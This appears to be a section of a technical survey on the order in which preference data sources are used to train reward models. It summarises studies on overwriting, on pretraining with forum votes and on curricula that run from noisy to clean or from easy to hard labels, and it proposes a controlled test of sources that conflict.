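In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured overwriting on the two halves of HH-RLHF. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one half and then the other, in both orders. They define accuracy as the share of test pairs on which training shifted the model towards the preferred response, compared with the starting model, so 50% means no overall change.

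| Training order | Harmlessness, after stage 1 | Harmlessness, after stage 2 | Helpfulness, after stage 1 | Helpfulness, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 41.1% | 59.7% | 66.1% | 55.4% |

In both orders, the second stage undid part of the first. The average margin in favour of the preferred response fell by 24% for harmlessness and by 69% for helpfulness. The model that finished on helpfulness was about two points more accurate on both objectives than the one that finished on harmlessness, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

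How much a model retains from earlier training also depends on the data. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, whose harmlessness labels are much easier to learn, accuracy on harmlessness stayed at about 96% after training on helpfulness.

The gradients of the old and new objectives were nearly at right angles in every setting the researchers measured. A single small step for the new objective should therefore barely affect the old one, so the damage probably builds up indirectly over many steps. A developer who looks only for opposing gradients would miss this damage.

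### Closeness, noise and difficulty

Developers have three main ways to order the sources. They can order them by closeness to the target population, with that population's labels last, because later labels can override what the model learned from earlier ones. They can order them by label noise, with careless labels first and careful ones last. Or they can order them by difficulty, with clear-cut pairs first and close calls last, in the hope that the model learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

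These principles can conflict. Specialists who compare two nearly equal medical answers may be the source closest to the target preferences and still often disagree with one another. Their labels would come last if sources were ordered by increasing closeness or difficulty, but first if the noisiest sources came first.

### Forum votes before human feedback

Preference pretraining means training a reward model on plentiful, loosely relevant preference data before fine-tuning it on target data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) tested it with 5.8 million pairs of StackExchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages. The answer or comment with more upvotes counted as better, as did the version of a Wikipedia passage left after an editor had removed suspected vandalism.

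They trained on these pairs once, at a tenth of the learning rate of ordinary language-model pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on a small target dataset at a tenth of that rate. The target datasets covered ethical judgements, plausible endings to short passages, and people's comparisons of summaries.

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly raised accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. Anthropic used the same stage in 2022 for the reward models it trained on HH-RLHF, so forum votes also had some influence on those models.

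#### Rankings that the model has to unlearn

Askell and colleagues got the best results by discarding the rankings. From each pair in which text A beat text B, they created two new pairs. In one, A tagged "good" beats A tagged "bad", and in the other, B tagged "bad" beats B tagged "good". The model then learns to recognise good and bad text without learning a fine ordering. This raised accuracy by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and by about 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000, compared with pretraining on the original rankings.

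The researchers suspected that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the target data rank things differently. To test this, they made up a ranking of 676 symbols and scrambled copies of it with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. They pretrained a model on each scrambled ranking and fine-tuned it on the original. The more scrambled the pretraining ranking was, the more fine-tuning data the model needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining.

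This is the most direct evidence here that a conflicting first source can do lasting harm even when the target labels come last. But the symbols have no content beyond their rank, so the test cannot show what else a network might learn from such a source. For example, a forum whose users have odd tastes can still teach a network to recognise a wrong answer.

The training loss also mattered. Pretraining with only the preference loss helped when fine-tuning data were very scarce, but with more data the model performed worse than one without pretraining. Adding a second loss, for predicting the words of the better text, fixed this, although the second loss barely helped by itself. Askell and colleagues think that a model trained with the preference loss alone learns shallow cues, such as length, that do not carry over to other tasks.

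### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues tested how preference pretraining improves with scale. They chose StackExchange data because it had transferred best in their comparison of forums. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. Each model trained on every pair once, in batches of 10,000, so a run took only about 1,500 steps.

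Throughout training, they measured log loss on three groups of outside tests. Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that looks good but contains an error or doesn't address the question. Objective tests have checkable answers. Subjective tests contain the choices of Arena users, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4.

| Tests | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
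| Adversarial | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Objective | No improvement | Weak improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved throughout |
| Subjective | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Votes on StackExchange partly reflect whether an answer works, which is probably why training on more of them keeps improving results on tests of correctness. But the model must also be able to tell whether an answer works. A small model that cannot follow a proof has to predict the proof's votes from other features, which will not help it on a mathematics benchmark.

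#### Why the subjective tests did not improve

Wang and colleagues attribute at least part of the failure to style. StackExchange voters tend to prefer longer answers, and the reward models exaggerated this preference early in training and learned the exceptions slowly after that. On held-out pairs where the longer answer had won, accuracy was 82% almost from the start and barely changed, while on pairs where the shorter answer had won, it began at 57% and climbed slowly.

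This progress can lower a model's score on a test whose judges like long answers. To separate style from content, the researchers added length and counts of lists, headings and bold text to the prediction, and fitted the weights of these features separately for each test. This correction made a large difference for Arena users and GPT-4, but hardly any for HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed stricter instructions. With it, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels.

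But style cannot be the whole explanation, because more training data did not improve performance on the subjective tests even after the correction. Wang and colleagues leave the reason open, though they suspect that forum voters and the judges disagree about other qualities too.

If they are right, two crowds can agree about which answers are correct and still want different answers. More votes from one crowd will then make the reward model better at identifying correct answers but won't bring it closer to the other crowd's tastes, which it can learn only from labels from the target population.

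The best amount of pretraining also depends on the criteria for judging answers. The researchers used the reward models to select the best of 256 answers, and other language models judged the selections. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is asked only to pick the better answer, the largest reward model did best after pretraining on 600,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value conciseness, it kept improving until about 10 million pairs. The selected answers kept getting shorter as pretraining continued.

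#### Fine-tuning after the votes

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned on three datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). They started from either plain Qwen2.5 or the version pretrained on votes. The table shows how many percentage points pretraining on votes added to accuracy, averaged over 18 test scores.

| Tests | 7B model, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B model, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
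|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The votes helped most when there were only 7,000 fine-tuning pairs. With 800,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing overall. Dataset size may not be the only cause, because people labelled HelpSteer2 while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

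The adversarial results also show overwriting in a reward model. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained model detected about 90% of the factual errors inserted into RM-Bench's chat answers. After fine-tuning, the 72-billion-parameter versions detected between 79% and 85%. Models fine-tuned on the same data without first being pretrained on votes scored within about a point of those figures, so fine-tuning had erased nearly all of the advantage of pretraining on this test.

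The votes also helped in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on their company's preference data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a language model. The forum stage raised scores on five in-house tests by 1 to 8 points, with the largest gain in coding. All these comparisons are between sequenced training and no forum data, so they don't show whether mixing the votes with the target labels would have worked as well.

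### From noisy labels to clean ones

The clearest test of ordering by noise comes from machine translation. In *Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection*, Wang, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) used about 300 million English–French sentence pairs from the web, many of them badly matched, and 5,500 trusted pairs. They trained a small model on the web data, then fine-tuned a copy on the trusted pairs. They counted a sentence pair as noisy if the original model gave the translation a higher probability than the fine-tuned copy did.

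The main model trained on all the pairs at first, then on a gradually shrinking set of cleaner ones, ending with the cleanest fifth. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the data in random order and another with the noise score reversed, so that it ended on the noisiest fifth. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Order | News | Patents |
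|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Noisy to clean | 35.2 | 46.9 |
| Clean to noisy | 32.6 | 40.9 |

Training in random order and then fine-tuning on the trusted pairs scored 34.0 on news, so ending with a tiny clean set gave much of the benefit. On a cleaner collection of 36 million sentence pairs, fine-tuning on the trusted pairs made no difference and the noisy-to-clean order added only 0.7 points.

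Reversing the order is the right kind of control, because it shows that a schedule does not help merely by dividing training into stages. But here the reversal also changes the mix of data. Under the researchers' schedule, the cleanest fifth of the pairs makes up about 57% of the examples the noisy-to-clean model trains on, and the noisiest fifth makes up the same share for the clean-to-noisy model. Some of the 2.6-point difference on news must therefore come from the choice of data. Oddly, the model trained mostly on noisy pairs also beat random order, which suggests that the score measures something besides noise.

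One could compute a similar score for preference labels by comparing how well a reward model predicts each label before and after fine-tuning on trusted pairs. A high noise score in translation usually means that the sentences don't match, but in preference data it could equally mean that a careful annotator followed a different rubric.

### From easy pairs to hard ones

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted preference pairs by difficulty. To make easy pairs, they told a language model to write one good response and one bad one. For hard pairs, they drew two ordinary responses and had a larger language model choose the better one. Pairs of intermediate difficulty combined an ordinary response with a deliberately good or bad one. The researchers trained the reward model in four stages of equal size and used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

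The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's responses to those of the original LLaMA-3-8B. Every row uses the same pairs.

| Order of the stages | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Random order of stages | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

Easy-to-hard reward models also matched human labels more often than conventional ones did, by 77% to 71% on harmlessness, 81% to 76% on helpfulness and 89% to 82% on summaries. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the conventional models were trained only on pairs of ordinary responses.

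The differences between orders are large, but difficulty may not be the cause. The easy-to-hard order ends on ordinary responses, the kind that the reward model has to score during reinforcement learning, while the reverse order ends on responses that a prompt had made artificially good or bad. Ending on the most relevant data could explain the result equally well.

Lin and colleagues found that language models label close pairs less accurately, so the training order that worked for them ran from clean labels to noisy ones, the opposite of the translation experiment. The random arm shuffles the stages but not the individual pairs, so the experiment has no ordinary run on the same data with all the pairs mixed together.

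*RESTL* (2025) also compares training orders. It trains reward models to judge translations from English into a formal language for timing requirements, such as how soon a machine must respond to a signal. The translation system was more accurate when its reward models were trained on easy examples first than when they were trained in other orders. However, the task is narrow, and the labels follow one consistent standard.

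*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard prompts from hard choices. A prompt is complex if a language model's answers to it vary widely in how predictable their wording is. A choice is hard if a judge gives the two responses similar scores. The two measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 on UltraFeedback. The researchers sorted the pairs by both measures into a three-by-three grid and trained Llama-3-8B on them with DPO, from the easiest cell to the hardest.

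| Order of training on UltraFeedback | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No stages | 8.15 | 35.2% |
| Stages filled at random | 8.08 | 34.5% |
| By score gap only | 8.28 | 38.5% |
| By score gap and prompt complexity | 8.48 | 41.2% |
| Model's own progress decides the next cell | 8.52 | 41.8% |

Random stages did slightly worse than no stages, so the gain must come from how the researchers sorted the pairs, though they did not test a hard-to-easy order. They also raised the MT-Bench score from 8.38 to 8.48 by adding pairs from the previous cell, equal in number to 20% of the current one. A developer training on whole sources in sequence could likewise bring back some earlier data to limit overwriting.

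### When the sources conflict

None of these curricula tests what happens when the sources disagree about what counts as better. All the stages within a curriculum share a single standard, so a later stage teaches finer distinctions and need not reverse what the earlier stages taught.

Sorting pairs by score gap would not keep two conflicting sources apart. Suppose a helpfulness judge scores a full answer to a risky question 3 points above a refusal, and a harmlessness judge scores it 3 points below. Under either judge's scores, the gap is wide and the pair counts as easy, so the conflicting labels would both fall in the same early stage. If the two judges' scores are averaged, the gap is zero and the pair counts as very hard. The curriculum would then leave the most contested pairs until last, when training on them can overwrite the most earlier learning.

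A proper test would use two sources that conflict on a known set of pairs and compare three reward models: one trained on a random mixture, one on source A and then B, and one on B and then A. All three would train on every pair the same number of times. Researchers would measure accuracy and log loss on both sources and on separate target labels. A fourth model, trained on a mixture with extra weight on the target source, would show whether sequencing does anything that data weighting cannot.

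No published experiment appears to have done this with reward models. Bhandari and colleagues reversed the order of two conflicting objectives, but they trained policies and compared the two orders with each other, not with a mixture. The HelpSteer2 experiment tried training on ratings before comparisons and the reverse, but the same annotators provided both. The symbol test suggests that training on a conflicting source first could make the results worse, so a developer who plans to do so should also train a model on the target labels alone for comparison.

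The learning rate needs as much care as the order, because it affects how much the last source overwrites what the model learned earlier. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, so if both sources share one run, the last source gets the smallest steps and may overwrite little. If each source has its own run, the last one gets a full-sized learning rate and may overwrite a great deal. Two laboratories could therefore train on the same sources in the same order and reach opposite conclusions about whether order matters, because they handled the learning rate differently.
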